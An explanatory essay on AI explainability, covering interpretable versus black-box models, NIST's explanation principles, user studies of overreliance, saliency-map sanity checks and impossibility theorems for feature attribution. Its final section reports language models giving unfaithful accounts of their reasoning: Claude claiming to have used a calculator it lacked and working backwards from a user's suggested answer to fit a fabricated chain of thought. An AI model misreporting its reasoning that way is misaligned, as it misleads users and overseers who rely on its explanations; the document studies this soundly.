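Even a copy with the right outputs can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a copy could use race to reproduce the scores of a system that did not use it. The journalists may have been right that the scores harmed Black defendants unfairly, but their model could not show how COMPAS produced those scores.

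She also worries about how people use these systems. She suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, and if clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The short rule list from CORELS needs only age, sex and criminal record, and its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS.

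This comparison is a good argument against secret scoring systems, but it isn't evidence about deep learning. As Rudin herself says, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her case against deep networks depends on whether readable models can match them.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, she says, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and then fixing them. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues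 entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

Her explanation is that many models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, at least one model in it is probably simple enough to read. Her argument is plausible when very different algorithms get similar scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for a particular problem, or that anyone can find it.

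Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker rule would let an organisation use a black box only if it also reported how accurate readable models were.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes lenders moving from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees because these predict better, even though regulators require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

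Recent studies often compare EBMs with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations. A single tree is easy to read, but a model can contain hundreds, which is too many for anyone to follow at once.

In some studies, the readable model performs almost as well as the others. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that screen for heart disease using survey answers. The readable model, an EBM, scored 0.8430, while XGBoost scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and a neural network 0.8432. TabICL, a foundation model (a large network trained beforehand on many other tables), scored highest, at 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes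 on a graphics processor.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188, followed by LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168. But the EBM's lead came from the 16 datasets that were artificial. Based on the published averages, LightGBM was narrowly ahead on the 24 real datasets, by about 0.001.

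In other studies, readable models performed worse than some black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. If each model ranked 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the readable model would get about 17 more pairs wrong. That might not matter to a shop predicting which customers will return, but it might matter to a hospital. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) had mixed results. On its regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, the EBM ranked above XGBoost and every other readable model, but still below other black boxes.

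The newest foundation models may be widening this gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. Foundation models did best on small datasets, but the best results overall came from combinations of different models, which are harder to interpret than any of the models in them.

*TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of one of these foundation models, reproduces a ranking of 41 methods on 142 datasets. The top foundation model won 83% of its comparisons with other methods, while the best linear model won 25%. This gap seems to count against readable models, though the ranking doesn't include an EBM or any other modern additive model. A random forest with default settings won only 22% of its comparisons, which shows that complexity alone doesn't make a model accurate.

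Developers may also have to try several readable models before they find a good one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, and a dataset's properties gave little help in choosing one. The methods that most strongly favor small models took much longer to train.

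For tabular data, the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranges from none to an amount that could matter, and nobody can know how much without testing. This supports Rudin's weaker rule. If a lender had to report the accuracy of a good readable model, the lender and its regulator would both learn how much accuracy, if any, the black box added.

### Images and language

Models that people can read directly work on tables because each column already has a meaning. A doctor can interpret a pulse of 110, but she can't learn anything about a tumour from a single pixel. An image model therefore has to build its own features from the pixels, and deep networks do this far better than any directly readable model.

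Rudin thinks that networks for images can still be partly readable. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the head in a new picture to the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to another's. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, a deep network still calculates how similar two heads are, so a birdwatcher can see which heads the network matched, but not why it gave them a high similarity score.

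No readable model can write an essay or answer questions across a wide range of subjects. Simple models can sort reviews or detect spam, but every system that holds a general conversation well is a large network. Rudin's advice to use a readable model therefore can't help someone who needs a chatbot, but it could help someone planning to use a chatbot for a decision that a short list of rules could make.

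The post-hoc methods are also awkward to apply to language models. A model produces a 300-token answer as 300 successive outputs, and SHAP would need to score every token in the prompt for each one. Developers of language models generally offer reasoning text, citations and documentation instead.

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. It can include calculations, plans and rejected answers. Some developers show users the whole text, and others show only a summary. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, and a user can check each step of an argument or a sum. But like a model's other accounts of its own reasoning, it may misstate how the model reached its answer.

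To cite sources, a system usually searches for web pages or documents related to the question, adds passages from them to the model's input, and has the model link its claims to those passages. A citation counts as evidence under NIST's definition, but it supports the claim without explaining how the model produced it. If a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1932 and links to the operator's website, the user can check the date but can't tell from the link whether the model took it from the website or had already learned it in training.

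Developers also publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses, and often include some information about its training. Phillips and colleagues count a model card as a declarative explanation because the user can't question it. A user might learn from a card that a model makes more mistakes in Welsh than in English, but not why it mistranslated a particular Welsh sentence.

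## When is an explanation understandable to the person who receives it?

A system meets NIST's Meaningful principle if the intended recipient understands its explanation. A page of Shapley values could therefore meet the principle for a bank's data scientist but not for an applicant the bank has refused. Phillips and colleagues tell developers to consider what their audience already knows and wants to find out. They add that people find different things meaningful as they gain experience with a system, so an explanation that suits a new user may be too basic for the same user a year later.

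### One refusal, three readers

The loan applicant from the previous section needs to know why the bank refused her, whether its facts are right, and what she can do next. A letter explaining that she would have been approved with either fewer missed payments or a higher income would let her check the bank's facts and tell her one change she could still make.

A developer at the bank would want to know why the applicant's payment history counted for more once the model had her income. Missed payments may really be a worse sign at that income, or the training data may contain a mistake. The letter doesn't show which is true, so the developer needs the data, the model and some similar cases.

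A regulator can learn very little from one letter. To find out whether the bank discriminates or whether its letters give the real reasons for the model's decisions, the regulator needs the decisions and stated reasons for thousands of applicants and a record of how the bank built and tested the model.

Stephen Kwan (2020) of San José State University asked NIST to judge understanding in the context of the decision or task. The applicant might understand every word of "Your payment history was unsatisfactory" and still not know what to do next. The 2020 paper by Phillips and Przybocki had included a similar requirement, that the explanation should let users complete their tasks, but NIST's final definition omits it.

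### Time and detail

Phillips and Przybocki place each situation on a grid, with how quickly the person has to respond on one axis and how much detail they need on the other. The police officer in their criminal case has little time and needs little detail, while the convict preparing an appeal has plenty of time and wants all the detail. They also apply the grid to a bank that recognises customers by voice.

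| Situation | Who wants the explanation | Time available | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login works | Customer | Almost none | Very little |
| The login works | Bank | Plenty | More, in case someone later reports fraud |
| The system fails and shuts the customer out | Customer | Almost none | Much more |
| The system fails and shuts the customer out | Bank | Little | Possibly more still, to fix the fault |

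The customer's needs change when the system fails, so a bank can't use the same explanation for customers in every situation. The grid, however, measures only the amount of detail. After a failed login, the customer and the bank's engineer both want more detail, but the engineer's error log would be useless to the customer.

### What people expect from an explanation

Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They also bring cognitive biases and social expectations to an explanation, so a complete list of causes may not satisfy them.

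For the loan applicant, the obvious question is why the bank refused her rather than approving her. A counterfactual explanation answers this well because it describes what would have led to approval. But if the bank approved her brother, who earns less, she may want to know why it treated them differently, and a list of the factors that raised her estimate won't tell her.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that, without an explanation, people expect an AI to make decisions similar to their own. Phillips and Przybocki think users will accept an explanation only if it fits their knowledge and intuition. But when an algorithm is better than people at a task, or finds a solution nobody would have thought of, its real reasons may seem wrong to users. Phillips and Przybocki suggest that in such cases perhaps only specially trained people with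 their own tools will understand the reasons, and these specialists will have to explain them to everyone else.

### How an output arose and what it means

A separate NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), argues that people who ask for an explanation may want to know either how a system produced its output or what the output means for a decision they have to make. The report calls the first an "explanation" and the second an "interpretation." When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

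These definitions are narrower than NIST's, which would count either statement as an explanation. They also differ from Rudin's, since she calls a model interpretable if people can read it. A doctor could read the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and might use it to find a fault in the model, without learning how to treat her patient.

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in several forms at once. One form is verbatim, such as an exact number. Another is the gist, a simple statement of what the number means. People prefer to make decisions with the least precise form that still makes a useful distinction.

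He gives the example of programs that classify online behaviour as malicious or harmless. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice might prefer the first, but an expert would see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if someone swapped its labels. The expert's gist is less precise than the numbers, but it leads to a better choice.

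A gist can also contain a hidden judgement. In Broniatowski's medical example, a system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms and their weights. The interpretation is that antibiotics are almost certain not to help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. But a 10% chance is not obviously negligible, and Broniatowski says that an expert might prescribe the drugs to be safe. Whoever writes "almost certain" has therefore made part of the doctor's decision. It would be safer to give the doctor both the gist and the number.

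He describes a loan system as a series of levels. The top level is the system's purpose, which is to recommend loans. Below it are the credit score, the neural network that calculates the score, the computation and finally the physical machines. Someone who asks "why?" about one level needs an answer from the level above, and someone who asks "how?" needs one from the level below. The developer works mostly at levels near the network, while the applicant wants explanations from near the top.

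### Testing whether someone understands

One way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the system will do, an ability called simulatability. The bank whose rule two applicants could work out from their letters grants a loan if income in thousands of dollars, plus five times the years in a job, is at least 60. In forward simulation, a person sees that an applicant has an income of $35,000 and four years in her job, and predicts the decision. Her total is 55, so the right answer is a refusal. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the bank refused her and predicts what it would have decided if she had been in the job for five years. Her total would have been 60, so she would have got the loan.

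People can sometimes predict a system's output without understanding the system, because the output often agrees with common sense. Hase and Bansal, whose work Phillips and colleagues describe, therefore measured how much an explanation changed people's accuracy in predicting the output. If people predict 70% of a bank's decisions correctly without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation accounts for only five percentage points. Isaac Lage and co-workers also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the task.

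Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people do a task. In one study, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with or without help from a machine. In another, they had to identify recipes from the ingredients of a typical example. Such tests are closer to what Kwan wanted, but people might score well because of the system's answer rather than its explanation.

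The easiest method is to ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. Robert Hoffman and co-workers published an Explanation Satisfaction Scale for this purpose. Ratings can identify explanations that people find tedious or confusing, but someone can feel satisfied and still be wrong about how the system works. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues set out to develop separate psychological measurements of explainability and interpretability.

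### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether a readable model helps its users. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. The models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the team presented the model.

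The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it by the standard of forward simulation.

They did not use it any better. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-fact black box. The model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better on average by copying it, though they still did better than people without a model.

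The team invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights had the information to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people shown a black-box model did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction.

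The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate every price before they saw a model. This let the team measure how far the model moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, the model predicts $1,000,000 and the person settles on $900,000, the weight given to the prediction is 100,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.5. People moved no further toward the predictions of the two-fact transparent model than toward those of the eight-fact black box. Calling the black box a human expert instead of a model made no difference either. This time, though, people who saw the model's internal weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

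Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments, and that making an estimate first had forced people to look at the apartments' details. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model. The warning helped people whether or not they saw the weights, and the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. This is consistent with information overload, though the warning also told people exactly where to look.

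In the first two experiments, people were worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices when they used the eight-fact transparent model, which showed them the most information. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to test. Phillips and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people could predict a less transparent model better. That is true of the eight-fact model, but the transparent two-fact model was the easiest to predict.

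The participants were members of the public using a simple linear model, and a professional valuer might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once. Transparency helped the team, which could design the strange apartments because it could see from the model how much a bathroom was worth.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Ideally, people would follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. Someone who always agrees with it also gets 80. If she instead overrules it on 10 of its 20 mistakes and on 5 of its right answers, she gets 85. But if she overrules it on 5 mistakes and 10 right answers, she gets 75. An explanation helps only if it improves her choice of when to disagree. If it merely makes the system more persuasive, it causes overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong.

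*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found both problems. People departed from the model on ordinary apartments and followed it too closely on the strange one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerns tutoring decisions, notes that people working with an AI may do better than people working alone but worse than the AI by itself. It also cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. This is a problem for the Meaningful principle because the people who most need a simple explanation may be the least able to tell when it supports a mistake.

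The kind of explanation seems to matter. *AI Knows Best?* reviews research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, and a wrong picture with matching wrong text could reinforce the error. When the picture and the text disagreed, people were more likely to question the AI.

Many experiments can't show whether people improved because of the explanation or just because they saw the system's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. That seems sensible, and it requires more than a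 satisfaction survey.

### Is accuracy more important than explanation?

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, told NIST that a system's accuracy probably matters more to users' trust than its explanations do. It imagined one weather program that is right 90% of the time but gives no reasons, and another that is right 70% of the time and lists the factors it used. Users might well prefer the first. Similarly, most drivers trust their anti-lock brakes without knowing how they work.

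Its main evidence was an experiment reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). The researchers recruited 327 people and kept the data of 286. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with help from a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some saw no explanation, while others saw about four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random.

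The table gives the average scores for trust, as people reported it in a questionnaire.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The Center correctly reported that accuracy had the largest effect and that no kind of highlighting raised trust. But with the 97% classifier, people changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. People who saw the faithful highlights said they trusted the classifier less, yet they adopted its mistakes more often. These percentages are rough because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make this change, and Papenmeier and colleagues say that this measure needs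 further testing.

The Center also inferred that inaccurate explanations may not easily mislead users of highly accurate systems, since people in the experiment had not trusted the inaccurate classifier whatever they saw. This doesn't follow, because people's responses to the 3% classifier don't show how they would treat an accurate one. Random highlights are also a poor test of deception because they often look like nonsense, whereas a false explanation can be plausible.

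Trust and understanding are different aims. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of someone else's missed payments will understand the decision better and rightly trust the system less. Papenmeier and colleagues measured understanding only by asking people to rate it, and the ratings were unreliable. The classifier that was 3% accurate always gave the opposite answer to the one that was 97% accurate, so it was just as predictable. People rated it as much less predictable, with average scores of about 2 compared with about 3.

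The Center is right that NIST should not assume that explanations increase trust. Its point about brakes is also fair while the brakes work. But a driver whose brakes have failed will want to know why, like the customer shut out of his bank account, and a high average accuracy does not explain what happened to either of them.

### Explanation by conversation

Chat assistants can now hold the two-way conversations that Phillips and colleagues could not find in 2021, and conversation suits the way people ask for reasons. The applicant could ask why the bank refused her and not her brother, and the assistant could ask whether they had applied for the same kind of loan. She could also stop when she had heard enough, which might reduce information overload. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks to see them.

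How much the assistant can usefully explain depends on its access to the loan model. If it can rerun the model with a different income, it can check its answer to "What if I earned more?" If it has only the applicant's refusal letter, it can put the letter into simpler words, but anything it adds about how the model reached its result is a guess, even if it sounds fluent.

The experiments with apartments and tweets used fixed displays, so they did not test whether conversation would help. To find out, researchers could give some people a written explanation and let others ask questions, then have both groups predict the system's decisions about new applicants. The system should get some of these new cases wrong, because an assistant that answers every doubt could make people better at predicting the system's decisions but less willing to overrule them.

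## How can anyone check that an explanation is true to the model?

An explanation can be clear and convincing and still be false. The Explanation Accuracy principle therefore requires an explanation to reflect how the system reached its output. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and it can illustrate all four combinations of right or wrong output and accurate or inaccurate explanation.

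| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer: a husky on grass, labelled "husky" | "There is no snow" | "It has the ears and muzzle of a husky" |
| Wrong answer: a husky on snow, labelled "wolf" | "There is snow" | "It has the ears and muzzle of a wolf" |

Most people would find the false explanations more convincing. A developer could use the true explanation of the wrong answer to learn what to fix. The false explanation of the right answer is the hardest to catch, because the answer is correct and the reason sounds sensible.

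A tester can measure a system's decision accuracy by comparing its outputs with known answers. Explanations usually cannot be checked this way, because nobody can look up the real reasons for an inference-opaque network's outputs. If they could, they would not need the explanation. Researchers can build a network whose outputs they can already explain, as Ribeiro's team did with the snow classifier, but a method that works on such a network may fail on another. For ordinary networks, they have to rely on indirect tests.

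### Agreement with a stand-in

Some post-hoc tools explain a black box with a simple stand-in model that people can read. The usual test counts how often the stand-in gives the same output as the black box.

Suppose a bank's model decides by postcode alone, approving everyone from the north of a city and refusing everyone from the south. A stand-in approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. Most people in the north earn more than that, and most in the south earn less.

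| Applicants | Number | Bank's model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, higher income | 48 | Approve | Approve |
| South, lower income | 47 | Refuse | Refuse |
| South, higher income | 3 | Refuse | Approve |
| North, lower income | 2 | Approve | Refuse |

The stand-in agrees with the bank's model on 95 of the 100 applicants, but none of its explanations are true. The bank would tell 47 people that it refused them because of their income, when the model never used their income.

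A tester could expose this stand-in by inventing applicants whose income and postcode would lead to opposite decisions, because the two models would always disagree about them. But the tester would first have to suspect that postcode mattered. Likewise, the pneumonia team could not have invented patients to test for patterns they had not thought of.

Phillips and colleagues accept this point, which Rudin made about the journalists' copy of COMPAS. They also warn that a dishonest developer can make explanation tools present an unfair model as fair.

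### Deleting what is supposed to matter

If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of an input that a model used, removing those parts should change the output. Wojciech Samek and co-workers tested saliency maps this way, and the procedure is simple:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record its score for the label, such as 0.90 for "dog".
2. Blank out the pixels that the map ranks highest and run the network again.
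3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking, recording how fast the score falls.

Suppose the score falls to 0.30 when the tester blanks out the map's top tenth of the pixels, but only to 0.85 when the tester blanks out a random tenth. Those top pixels then matter more to the score than most.

A photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score might fall because the dog's head is missing or because the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar pictures. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, but holes clustered on one object may be unfamiliar in a different way from scattered holes.

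Sara Hooker and co-workers dealt with this by removing the supposedly important pixels from the images, retraining the network on what was left, and measuring how much its accuracy fell. Because the retrained network has learned from images with missing pixels, a large fall suggests that those pixels carried information not available in the rest of the image.

However, the retrained network is a different network, and it may learn to use other information in place of what was removed. If the bank removed postcodes from its data and retrained its model to match the old decisions, the new model could use income and still match 95% of them. The tester would see only a small drop and might conclude that postcodes hardly mattered, although the original model had used nothing else. Retraining is therefore a better test of which information the task needs than of why a particular model gave its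 answer.

Another kind of test adds a little random noise to the input and measures how much the explanation changes. Phillips and colleagues cite work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and co-workers, who found that small changes to an image can greatly change many saliency maps. This is a problem if the network's own behaviour has barely changed. But a stable explanation can also be false, since a tool that attributed every refusal to income would give the same explanation even when income was not the reason.

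### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map with a trained network, replaced the weights in the top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this one layer at a time, moving down until the whole network was random.

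The team used a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The simplest maps, which score each pixel by the slope of the output with respect to it, changed as the team scrambled the networks' weights. Grad-CAM maps changed too. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map however much of the network was scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. A developer can't use a map to find faults in a network if the map looks the same after the learned weights are scrambled.

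For some methods, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. One was Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. As the team randomised the model's layers, the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, changed so much that the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed this, because the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised.

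Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the image itself. These methods multiply each slope by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the blank image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the network has learned. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map even if the slopes are meaningless.

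The team also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Again the slope maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. The team compares the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stayed the same after that, it could not have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

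Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in an image without any network or training. This may be why people find such maps plausible, since they would expect a dog classifier to use the dog's outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the task. If an image contains only one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one might both highlight it even if the mapping method works properly. The paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. It passed the test as well as the plain slope maps did.

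This is a fair defence of guided backpropagation, which can sometimes give the right answer. But the 2018 result still holds for ordinary photographs, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Passing the test isn't strong evidence that an explanation is true to the model either. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

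### What a feature score can't tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a positive SHAP score to infer that more of the variable would raise the output can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference.

Here are two models that score loan applicants by income alone, with higher scores for better applicants. The three incomes are equally common.

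| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $60,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For an applicant who earns $40,000, both models give a score of 0.6, so her income gets a SHAP value of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 under both. If she earned $60,000 instead, her score would rise to 0.7 under Model A and fall to 0.4 under Model B. (Model B might suit a subsidised loan meant for people on modest incomes.) Someone who sees only the SHAP value can't tell her whether a raise would help.

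The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. When a model adds up the separate effects of its variables, a linear method scores each variable only on its own effect. The theorem also requires models flexible enough for their response to the inputs to bend in a few places, which neural networks easily are.

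Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" when it does fall, and specificity is the chance of answering "rises" when it does rise. Each is measured on the model where the person does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of reading the scores can do better, because any score can come from either a rising model or a falling one.

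This result covers the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks, picked 20 examples, and changed one variable at a time to see how the network's output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a variable would raise the output and at identifying which variables the output depended on.

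Simpler methods, including plain slopes and LIME, did much better on some of the tables and no better than guessing on others. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The image results matter less because the questions were about single pixels, and few people want to know what one pixel does.

Such mistaken inferences could have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules could be relaxed. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow, although the conclusion could still be true.

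Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model many times, much as a bank can to check a counterfactual. This works well for one variable, but testing several at once takes many more runs. The team considers a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray and asks whether changing the pixels' values by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the team's formula for a single pixel, five runs would be enough.

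*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input can't describe even very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and argues for scoring the group as a whole. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only when a review contains both "not" and "good". Deleting either word lowers the output by 1, which suggests a score of 1 for each. But deleting both also lowers it by 1, not the 2 that those scores add up to. Giving the pair a single score of 1 avoids this problem.

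### Why methods disagree

Two methods can disagree about the same output because they measure different things. For the applicant under Model B, SHAP gives her income a positive value because people with her income score above average. A method based on slopes gives it a negative value because earning more would lower her score. If the bank reported both values without explaining what each measures, she would reasonably think one was wrong.

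Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often this disagreement occurs in a family of very simple formulas with one variable. A complete and linear method gave the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. The figure depends on the family they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it shows that disagreement doesn't require a large or complicated model. The same method can also give different results depending on its starting point. In their experiments, Integrated Gradients generally did worse when its path started from all zeros instead of the lowest value of each variable, and nobody could have known in advance which starting point would suit the task.

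*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of variables by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when variables are strongly correlated and several models fit the data equally well, as in Rudin's Rashomon set. Suppose the bank trains its model twice with different random starting weights. The two versions are equally accurate, but one relies more on income and the other more on postcode. A faithful ranking puts income first for one version and postcode first for the other, while a stable ranking is the same for both. A complete ranking has to put one of the two variables above the other, so it either changes between versions or is wrong about one of them.

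For an applicant, stability seems the right thing to give up, because she wants to know why this particular model refused her. If a retrained model would have refused her for a different reason, a true explanation should change too. She might also want to know that the reason depended on the random numbers used to start training. Losing stability matters more to a researcher who wants to learn what causes people to default, and who would do better to report income and postcode as tied.

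### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give a plausible but false account of its own reasoning. The researchers who had traced the answer "Austin" through features for Texas also studied how Claude added 36 and 59 to get the correct answer, 95. They found two paths. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other worked out only that the last digit was 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when a user asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

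Claude's explanation is a correct way to add the numbers, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model used a different method. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do it separately during training. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found an unfamiliar method in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers along a helix and add them by what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. This is like turning a dial with ten marks, where moving nine marks forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 15.

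A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to get there, but the chain of thought doesn't always describe what the model did. The researchers saw Claude 3.5 Haiku compute the square root of 0.64 in the way it described. But when it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and seemed to be guessing.

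In another version, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from his answer, divided 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The real value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought changed to reach the new number. On the square root problem, the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers chose these cases with a good idea of what they would find, so the cases show that false reasoning happens but not how often.

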